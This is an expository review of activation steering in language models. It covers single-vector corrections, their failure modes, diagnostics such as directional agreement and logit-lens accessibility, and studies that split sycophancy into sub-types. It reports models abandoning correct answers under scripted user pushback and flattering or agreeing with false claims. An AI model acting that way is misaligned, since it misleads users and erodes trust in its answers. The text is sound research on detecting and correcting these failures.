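# Steering language models away from failures that no single direction captures: affine, multi-vector and nonlinear corrections

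## What does steering with a single direction assume?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. In the simplest and most common form, a researcher computes one fixed vector from examples of an unwanted behaviour, such as inventing facts or flattering the user, and adds a multiple of it to the model's internal state whenever the model produces text. Sometimes this works very well, but often it helps on some inputs and does nothing, or causes harm, on others. Researchers have proposed richer corrections that rescale the internal state as well as shift it, use several vectors, apply only when needed, or move the state along a curve. Whether these fix the failures depends on what the simple version assumes.

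### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, it converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in much steering research, has 32 layers. Each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

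Each layer computes something from the current hidden state and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Adding a vector is therefore a natural way to intervene, since every layer already does the same. Anything added to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this.

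### From two sets of examples to one vector

To build a correction, a researcher collects a failure set, in which the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and a contrast set of matching examples in which it does not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made the match very close. They took multiple-choice questions and fed each one to the model twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter. A question about short-sightedness, for instance, might offer ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week. The two versions differ by a single token, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at that token. The difference-of-means vector is then

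r = (mean hidden state of the failure set) − (mean hidden state of the contrast set).

With paired examples, this equals the average difference within pairs, so whatever the two members share, such as topic and wording, cancels out. Other features that accompany the behaviour in the examples do not cancel. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as contamination by factors that occur together with the target in the dataset. If the flattering answers in a failure set are also the cheerful ones, r will contain some cheerfulness.

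A steering vector can be computed from very few examples. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely between draws, while vectors from 200 to 500 examples nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Averaging over more examples removes only sampling noise, so a contaminant that runs through the whole dataset remains in the vector.

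### Adding the vector, or removing its direction

Given r, there are two standard edits. Activation addition gives every hidden state the same push:

x becomes x + αr,

where α is the steering strength. Since r points towards the failure here, a correction uses a negative α. Directional ablation instead deletes whatever component the state has along r. With r̂ for r scaled to length one, and x · r̂ for the component of x along it,

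x becomes x − (x · r̂) r̂.

An invented example shows how their effects differ. Suppose the component along r̂ is 0 for failure-free states, 8 for half of the failure set and 2 for the other half. The failure mean is then 5, so r has length 5.

| Hidden state | Component before | After addition, α = −1 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the failure strongly | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Shows it weakly | 2 | −3 | 0 |
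| Does not show it | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Addition leaves the first state under-corrected and makes the other two overshoot. A larger strength, α = −1.6, would bring the strong case to exactly 0 but push the healthy state to −8. No choice of α gets all three right, because addition shifts every state by the same amount, so the differences between them remain. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make this objection about refusal. Addition does not adjust for how much of the behaviour a state already shows, so at the same strength a model may refuse a harmful prompt and answer a harmless one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the effect of steering is roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapers off beyond that range.

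Ablation looks better in the table only because the example put the healthy states at zero. It also has no adjustable strength, so it can remove a component but cannot halve or reverse it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that addition uses the length of r, while ablation uses only its direction. Ablation also ignores the sign of r, so ablating r and ablating −r are the same operation. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) uses this property in a test on sentiment.

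The two edits also differ in where people apply them. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. Ablation usually acts at every layer, since later layers can write the deleted component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model. The direction accounted for most of the derailed responses, but not all. After its removal, 9 of 50 completions still derailed in one half of the experiment and 5 of 50 in the other.

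### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The usual justification for steering with a single direction is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input, from grammatical gender to truthfulness, as directions in the space of hidden states. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also found that people mean different things by it. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, that every feature has a direction. The weak version, that some features do, is nearly impossible to refute, because one can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a single model, layer, feature and dataset.

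For steering it helps to take the hypothesis apart into three claims:

1. One can read the behaviour along a direction.
2. Changing the hidden state along that direction changes the behaviour.
3. The same change suits every context.

Researchers test the first claim with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts whether the feature is present from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

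The second claim is about cause, and it does not follow from the first. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, yet 29 configurations of fixed linear steering, tested on 1,273 questions, left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. The probe was weak, because always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, so the signal that steering failed to use was faint. Still, the failure direction overlapped heavily with directions the model needs for the task, since steering along the part common to all wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

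Steering can also work where a readout fails. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on 12 small tasks, such as naming an antonym, and checked whether each model's own output step could extract the right answer from the unsteered hidden states. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although this readout failed at every layer. In only 3 did the readout work and steering fail. A small neural network found the missing information in 5 of the 10, so whether information can be read from the hidden states depends partly on the method used to read it.

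Even when reading and steering both work, they may need different vectors. Yao and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If we stretch one axis of the space to twice its length and adjust the model so that its outputs stay the same, a displacement along that axis doubles, while a probe's weight on it halves. The two vectors are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes that detection and steering vectors for one concept can be very different, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures the difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the model's answer only 21 to 64% as much as the difference-of-means vector did at the same level of side effects. This is evidence for steering with the difference of means and against choosing a correction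 by how well it classifies.

For simple concepts, the first two claims tend to both be true. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 controlled families of two-way concepts and found that how accessible a concept was to a linear readout predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This result may not extend to hallucination and flattery, which are not simple two-way concepts.

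The third claim matters most for the methods discussed here. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) calls it universality, meaning that the same direction applies whatever the context. Activation addition assumes more, because it also fixes the distance each state moves. Suppose each failing hidden state needs its own displacement to become healthy. The single vector closest to all of these displacements, in total squared distance, is their average, and the mean squared error it leaves is their variance. If the target for each state is the contrast member of its pair, that average is exactly −r. So the difference-of-means vector is the best constant correction for its examples in this sense, but computing it doesn't show how much the displacements vary. Ablation lets the distance vary, but it still moves every state along the same line and gives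 each one the same component in that direction.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested universality directly in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a "factuality" direction on general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, then replayed conversations to the model and checked where questions fell along that direction. General questions kept their places, but questions about the conversation's own topic flipped, so that false answers lay on the "factual" side. Steering along such a direction could also have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. The main examples were extreme, including a role play in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. They refute the assumption that a direction keeps its meaning in every context, but they don't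 show how often ordinary use would produce such a reversal.

A single direction can fall short in at least five ways:

- The zero point may be wrong, because failure-free states often sit at some other value along r, a flaw for which Marshall and colleagues propose a correction.
- The spread may be unequal: if failing states scatter more widely than healthy ones, a shift moves the centre of the cloud and leaves its shape alone.
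- One name may cover several sub-behaviours with different directions, and their average may fit none of them.
- The right correction may depend on context, as in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed.
- The states may lie on a curve, as they do for the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, so that the step from one day to the next keeps changing direction.

### Why one vector is still the baseline to beat

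Despite its many ways to fail, people still use a single vector because it takes little compute and often works. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one GPU to make a vector, because the model only has to run forwards, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of choosing a hallucinated answer was 0.54 without steering, 0.42 after subtracting the hallucination vector and 0.78 after adding it. Results for flattery were less consistent. Subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60. Larger multipliers damaged the text, so the researchers kept to a modest range. Averages can also hide failures on individual samples. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering pushed about a third of test samples the wrong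 way.

Steering with a single direction does not require the linear representation hypothesis to be true in general. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that linearity is still a useful basis for steering when it is only approximate or local.

The main advantage of a single vector is that it has few parameters to fit. In a model with 4,096-number hidden states, r has 4,096 entries, all of them plain averages, and the user tunes only the strength and perhaps the layer. A general affine map, which replaces x with Wx + b, has about 16.8 million entries. Given 250 pairs of examples, infinitely many such maps would send every failing state exactly to its healthy partner, but they would differ considerably from one another on other inputs. Braun describes the choice as a trade-off between approximation error, where the correction is too simple for the behaviour, and estimation error, where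 it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. A single vector has high approximation error and low estimation error. A richer method can easily look better on the failure set used to build it, so the comparison with a single vector has to use inputs that were not used for fitting.

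## How can one tell that one direction is not enough?

Suppose an unwanted behaviour occurs in two contexts, and only two coordinates of the hidden state matter. Correcting a failing state requires shifting it by (2, 0) in context A and by (0, 2) in context B. If the failure set contains equally many examples from each context, the best constant correction is the average of the two shifts, (1, 1).

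| Correction applied | Still missing in A | Still missing in B | Length of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (2, 2) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) | 2 |

The average correction moves each state half the distance it needs and also moves it 1 unit along the other axis, where it needs no change. Doubling the correction removes the failure in both contexts, but it also doubles the unwanted movement to 2 units, which leaves each state as far from its target as it was with no correction. A researcher who measured only the failure would miss this error.

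If context B needs (−2, 0) instead, the average is (0, 0), so the method produces no vector, even though each context has a correction that works. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. If 60% of the examples come from A and 40% from B, the average is (0.4, 0), which helps A slightly and moves every state in B the wrong way. Multiplying this vector by five corrects A fully but leaves B 4 units from its target instead of 2.

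### Inputs that move the wrong way

To find such reversals, researchers have to measure the effect on each input separately. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, did this for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the logit (a token's score before conversion to a probability) of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They recorded this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the steerability. They call an input anti-steerable if the slope is negative, which means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

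In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. In some, including the one about short-sighted choices, the slopes formed two separate clusters, as in the 60/40 example. Part of the cause was a bias towards particular answer options. The researchers had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour so that a preference for "A" or "B" would cancel out of the vector. Even so, the models were easier to steer when the behaviour's answer carried a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No", and the favoured option differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Two clusters therefore show that the vector works for some inputs and not others, but the difference between those inputs may be unrelated to the meaning of the behaviour.

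Braun and colleagues tested steering vectors on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Depending on the dataset, the vector moved 3% to 50% of samples the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, it raised the logit difference by 2.74 on average and moved 17.5% of samples the wrong way. In the least steerable group, the average gain was 0.29, and 48.3% of samples moved the wrong way.

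A share near one half is ambiguous because this count includes every decrease, however small. It could come from two groups of inputs that need strong corrections in opposite directions, or from a vector that has almost no effect beyond small random increases and decreases. Only the sizes of the individual effects can distinguish these cases. The first calls for a correction that depends on context, while the second may mean that the researcher has not found the behaviour.

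### Do the training differences agree?

Braun and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the examples used to build the vector. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two hidden states of pair i, and r for the average of all these differences. The directional agreement of a dataset is the average, over all pairs, of the cosine similarity

cos(dᵢ, r) = (dᵢ · r) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖r‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. In the first example above, both contexts have a cosine of 0.71 with the average. In the 60/40 example, A has a cosine of 1 and B of −1, which gives an agreement of 0.2.

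Agreement averaged 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets and fell group by group to 0.19 in the six least steerable. Across all 36 datasets, Braun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.76 between agreement and the average steering effect, and of −0.78 between agreement and the share of reversed samples. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the datasets in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated.) They measured steering on questions that were not used to build the vectors, so agreement predicted the results of steering on new questions.

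A cosine of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, so even where steering works well, most of each pair's difference lies outside the direction of the steering vector. The least steerable datasets have a cosine of 0.19. By comparison, 250 unrelated vectors of equal length would have an average cosine of about 0.06 with their own mean, so the differences in these datasets do share some common direction.

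Low agreement can also have a harmless cause. An average of 0.2 arises when contexts conflict, as in the 60/40 example, but also when every pair has the same useful component plus a much larger irrelevant component of its own. In the second case, one vector is enough for the correction. Braun and colleagues describe the differences in the least steerable group as dispersed, or even at right angles to the vector. That fits irrelevant variation, or several unrelated corrections, better than two opposed sets of differences.

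In a longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun divides the average length of the individual differences by the length of r. This ratio is 1 if all differences point the same way and grows as they cancel. It was close to 2 in the most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable. This is nearly the same finding as before, since the ratio is the reciprocal of the agreement when all differences have equal length. The relative spread of the lengths looked similar in steerable and unsteerable datasets, and Braun concludes that steering fails mainly because the differences point in different directions, and much less because their lengths vary.

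If that is right, a method that only adjusts how far each state moves along r would miss most of the problem. But the argument has a gap, because most of each difference lies outside the direction of r. The total length of the difference is therefore a poor measure of how far the state needs to move along r, and that distance could still vary a great deal.

Changing the prompts can also raise agreement without improving the correction. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour in front of each question. With two of these kinds, the differences agreed so closely that a vector from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from the full set. Yet no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and the share of reversed samples stayed between 29% and 43%. A likely reason is that the same instruction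 precedes every question in a dataset and leaves the same trace in every hidden state. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but is a poor target for improving a vector.

### Are the two sets separate along the vector?

The second warning sign concerns the hidden states themselves. Project every state onto the line that runs through the two means, so that each state becomes one number. Let m₊ and m₋ be the means of the two sets along this line, and v₊ and v₋ their variances. The discriminability index is

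d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋) / 2),

the distance between the means in units of the typical spread. When d′ is large, the two sets form tight, separate clouds, and one shift carries nearly every failing state into the healthy cloud. When it is small, the clouds overlap, and any single shift misplaces many states.

Across the 36 datasets, d′ had a rank correlation of 0.71 with directional agreement, and Braun found that d′ also predicted the size of the steering effect and the share of reversed samples. The clouds were completely separate for a dataset about willingness to accept harmless changes to one's goals, but overlapped widely for one about average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average happiness. These correlations all come from one model and one question format. Braun notes that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour could be the common cause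 of high agreement, clean separation and successful steering.

Sets that overlap along r may still separate along another direction. Braun also fitted linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that looks for the direction with the most separation between sets relative to the spread within them. Along its direction, even a dataset that steered badly split cleanly. This is not evidence that averaging missed a better direction, because the split was measured on the same examples used to fit the classifier. There were 1,000 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers, and in that many dimensions some flat boundary will almost always split 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

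### A capitulation direction that disappeared

The same trap can make a behaviour seem to have a steering direction when it has none. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then sent one of four scripted objections: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that everyone else disagrees. Qwen changed 41.8% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama changed 43.1%.

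The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the model's second answer. To keep a question's topic from influencing the direction, they used only questions on which the model gave in to some objections and resisted others. For each question, they subtracted the mean "resisted" state from the mean "gave in" state, and they averaged these differences over questions. They scored the resulting direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "gave in" state lies further along it than a randomly chosen "resisted" state. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the separation is perfect.

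In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction reached 0.81 on the data used to compute it, and between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. Scoring this well at every layer is suspicious. The hidden states had about 30 times as many dimensions as there were examples, which is enough for a difference of means to separate almost any labelling of the data it was computed from. The direction scored 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation.

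For the main experiment, Aamir and Bin Adil combined four safeguards:

- They left out one whole question at a time, computed the direction from the others, and scored the conversations about the missing question. Leaving out single conversations would not do, because those about one question are near-duplicates.
- They shuffled the "gave in" and "resisted" labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
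- They ran the same procedure on a direction that had to exist, the one between prompts with and without an objection.
- They fixed a pass mark of 0.70 in advance.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the data used to compute the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On questions left out | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled labels, mean plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control direction, on questions left out | 1.000 | 1.000 |

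The direction scored marginally above the shuffled-label threshold in Qwen and below it in Llama. Both scores were well below the pass mark, although Llama's score on its own data would have passed.

The perfect control scores show that the procedure works, but they are weak evidence that it can detect a subtle signal, because a prompt with an objection is longer and contains different words. A better argument is Aamir and Bin Adil's point that a true score of 0.62 to 0.65 would have stood out clearly from the scores for shuffled labels.

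The null result applies only to one direction, at one token position, in two very small models. The models always chose their most probable token, so the prompt fully determined whether they would give in, and the relevant information must have been in their hidden states. It may be at other positions or in a nonlinear form. Aamir and Bin Adil mention work by Genadi and colleagues in which steering a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, worked against sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), but steering along directions found in the residual stream did not.

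They also pooled all four objections. Plain doubt changed the most correct answers in Qwen (49.7%), while the emotional appeal changed the most in Llama (52.4%). If giving in to doubt and giving in to an upset user are different sub-types of sycophancy, each with its own direction, the pooled average would be weak for the reason given in the opening example.

Aamir and Bin Adil planned to try steering only if their test passed, so they never did. Their result leaves open whether a vector found another way would reduce capitulation.

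### Can the model's own output step read the concept?

Another approach is to choose a readout that has no freedom to overfit. A model already contains one, the final step that turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. Applying this step to the hidden states of earlier layers is a technique known as the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses it to define the linear accessibility of a concept at a layer:

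A_lin = the share of prompts for which the output step, applied at that layer, ranks the correct next token first.

For "Paris is the capital of", the correct token would be "France". A second measure, A_mlp, first passes the hidden state x through a small trained neural network f and applies the output step to x + f(x). The difference A_mlp − A_lin is the probe gap. It is meant to measure how much the layer contains in a form that the output step cannot yet use. The two numbers together sort cases into three types:

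| A_mlp | A_lin | Reading | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not contain the concept yet | No steering method works there |
| High | Low | The concept is present in a nonlinear form | A difference-of-means vector fails; nonlinear methods might work |
| High | High | The output step can use the concept directly | A difference-of-means vector works |

The last row relies on the output step being roughly linear, so the effect of adding a vector depends on which tokens the output step would favour if it received that vector alone. Steering works if those are the intended tokens. The paper's rule of thumb is to avoid difference-of-means steering when A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer and to consider it promising above 0.1. For a concept about continents, A_lin peaked at 0.70, and adding the vector raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B.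 For concepts to do with odd and even numbers, A_lin mostly peaked below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

The high correlations reported earlier between A_lin and steering success come partly from concepts like these, where both are close to zero. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only 0.50 to 0.52 in two others. The correlation also depends on careful design, and the paper found no significant relationship across five less uniform groups of tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies.

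Two concepts were exceptions to the rule even in the controlled comparison. One was a parity concept with an A_lin of 0.27 and almost no steering effect. When the output step received only this concept's vector, it ranked the target token "odd" 13,440th, so the vector pointed in a direction irrelevant to the target. The other was gender, with an A_lin of 0.50. Its vector favoured the target "she", but the probability rose by only 0.012. The paper attributes the small rise to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, though that would seem to leave plenty of room for an increase. The paper also lists practical reasons why a readable concept may steer weakly: fewer than ten examples of the target, many possible answers, or near-synonyms that share the probability.

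The middle row of the table matters most here because a researcher would use it to conclude that a straight vector is the wrong tool, but it has the weakest support. Its clearest example is geography in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where A_mlp reached 1.00 and A_lin only 0.28. But the model answered just 60% of the geography prompts correctly. A probe that outperforms the model has presumably learned part of the task during its own training, so the gap overstates what the hidden states contain. The paper also did not test whether nonlinear steering succeeds in such cases. Steering can also succeed when A_lin is low, as Nadaf's ten steerable but unreadable cases show.

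Other geometric predictors have done less well. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examined features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One might expect a feature to be harder to steer cleanly the closer its direction is to another in the dictionary. The rank correlation between this closeness and steerability was −0.49 in the condition with the strongest signal. A measure of how often features were active together was an unreliable predictor.

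### What does a failed vector prove?

A vector that fails may have been applied at the wrong layer. Many researchers steer at the middle layer by habit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a vector meant to replace London with Paris had no effect at layer 13, the middle, but at layer 22 it led the model to complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Probe accuracy doesn't show which layer to steer, since a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. A wrong layer is a less likely explanation for the reversals in Llama 2, because Tan and colleagues tried all layers on separate validation questions and found that nearly the same one was best for many datasets.

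Poor data is harder to exclude. Tan and colleagues name small or low-quality datasets as one possible reason why some behaviours resisted steering, alongside a nonlinear representation and a behaviour that the model treats as several. A language model wrote most of the questions. Braun's comparison of seven kinds of prompt is evidence against blaming the prompt format, since the same datasets steered well or badly in every format. However, all seven used the same questions, so any fault in those would have affected every vector.

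The easiest alternative explanation to test is that the direction is right but the push is too weak. If so, the effect should grow with strength on nearly all inputs. If the effect has a negative slope on many inputs, a larger multiplier makes those inputs worse. This test is not sufficient, as the opening example shows. When one input needs a correction of (2, 0) and another needs (0, 2), more strength removes the failure on both, and only measuring side effects would reveal the damage to each input along the axis that needed no correction.

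The cause may also lie in the particular model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors, which compress worked examples of a task into one vector so that the model can do the task without seeing the examples. They used 11 tasks, such as translation and naming capitals, and up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and they searched every layer for the best place to intervene. Results on the same tasks varied widely between models, so a failure in one model is weak evidence about the behaviour in general. But Tan and colleagues found that datasets ranked similarly by steerability in their two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and took steerability to be mostly a property of the dataset. They used a different kind of vector, however, and only two models.

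Even when all these rival explanations are excluded, a single vector's failure doesn't show what should replace it. The behaviour may require several straight directions, a different direction in each context, or a path along a curve, which can only be established by measuring curvature. Changing only the number of directions gives more direct evidence. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the single vector as the case k = 1 of a correction with k directions, each with its own strength. Adding the k directions tests whether they are sufficient to produce the behaviour, and deleting all of them from the hidden state tests whether they are necessary. If two directions succeed on new inputs where the best single vector fails at every layer and strength, one direction was not enough.

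A researcher who already suspects that two contexts need different corrections can run a simpler test. The researcher computes a separate vector for each context, using enough examples to make it stable, and tries both vectors on new inputs from each context. In the opening example, each vector would fix the failure completely in its own context and not at all in the other. If both vectors work equally well in both contexts, the failure has a cause other than the difference between those contexts.

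## Do failures with the same name share a direction?

Outputs that share a name such as sycophancy or hallucination look alike to a reader, but the model may produce them in different ways. If it does, a failure set collected under one name mixes examples that need different corrections. For four such failures, researchers have computed a separate difference-of-means vector for each suspected sub-type. Some compared the directions of these vectors, while others steered with each one and measured the effect on the other sub-types. The two methods often lead to different conclusions.

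### Sycophancy: agreement and praise

Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a correction for sycophancy has to reduce agreement with false claims without reducing agreement with true ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent these two kinds of agreement differently. In a typical prompt, the user says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The prompts covered arithmetic and eight collections of simple facts. The researchers varied whether the user's claim was true and, separately, whether the reply contained praise such as "You are brilliant". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that an error could not come from ignorance.

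In Qwen3 30B, the main directions for sycophantic agreement (with a false claim) and genuine agreement (with a true one) had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, while later layers distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

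The table below shows the effect of steering with each vector. The first number in each cell is the change in the vector's own behaviour, and the second is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Vector | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
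| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

For the two kinds of agreement, the small side effects are weaker evidence of separate directions than they look, because one general agreement vector could produce the same pattern. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Adding a vector that makes the model agree more with everyone would raise agreement with false claims, but agreement with true claims had almost no room to rise. Subtracting the same vector would lower agreement with true claims, but agreement with false claims had almost no room to fall.

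Two further tests partly answer this objection. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the part of each vector's effect that the directions of the other two behaviours could explain, and the remainder still steered selectively. They also tested questions about common misconceptions, where the unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs, so steering could raise or lower that rate. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and the genuine-agreement vector changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. The effects were small in a benchmark of longer conversations. The sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, and the genuine-agreement vector 0.02 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5.

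*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics, the model agreed with the user an average of 93% of the time, whichever side the user took. It also agreed with statements of settled fact, such as that the Earth is round, 96% of the time. Buchan then computed a single vector from all agreeing and disagreeing replies and used it to steer the model towards disagreement. Sycophantic agreement on the seven topics fell by 89%, while agreement with the facts fell by 14%.

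The vector was therefore not specific to sycophancy, but its effects on the two kinds of agreement differed greatly. The reason is unclear, because the vector had equal components along both. The two kinds did differ in other aspects of their geometry. The sets of directions along which each varied most had a similarity of 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. Buchan steered at layer 8, and a general agreement signal there would be consistent with what Vennemeyer and colleagues found in early layers. The vector was built from a mixture of both kinds of agreement, so its side effect on facts does not show that a vector built only from sycophantic agreement would have the same flaw.

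### Sycophancy about facts and about opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself have sub-types. A model can accept a false claim it has just corrected, or endorse an opinion after declining to take sides on it. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, wrote conversations of both kinds and ended each with one of ten stock pushback phrases. They sorted the models' replies into sycophantic and non-sycophantic and kept 500 of each per sub-type. Then they tested whether a probe or steering vector built from one sub-type worked on the other.

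| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of factual probe on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

Steering showed the same pattern. In Gemma, either vector changed the rate of either kind of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of strengths. In Llama, the factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and the opinion vector changed it by 11, while the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and the factual vector changed it by 19. Whether the two behaviours share a direction therefore depends on the model, and a researcher cannot settle it by analysing the concept of sycophancy. Llama's vectors also transferred better than their nearly right angle suggests, since the opinion vector had half the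 factual vector's effect on factual sycophancy and the factual vector had about a third of the opinion vector's effect on opinion sycophancy.

Baez and colleagues then compared two ways of correcting Llama. With one vector computed from both sub-types together, the lowest rates they reached before too many replies became unclassifiable were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With both vectors applied at separately chosen strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. The improvement for opinions is substantial, but the comparison is biased towards the pair of vectors, because two strengths offer many more combinations to try than one, and the lowest result among many tends to be lower by chance. The 9% and 7% may also come from different pairs of strengths, in which case no single setting achieves both.

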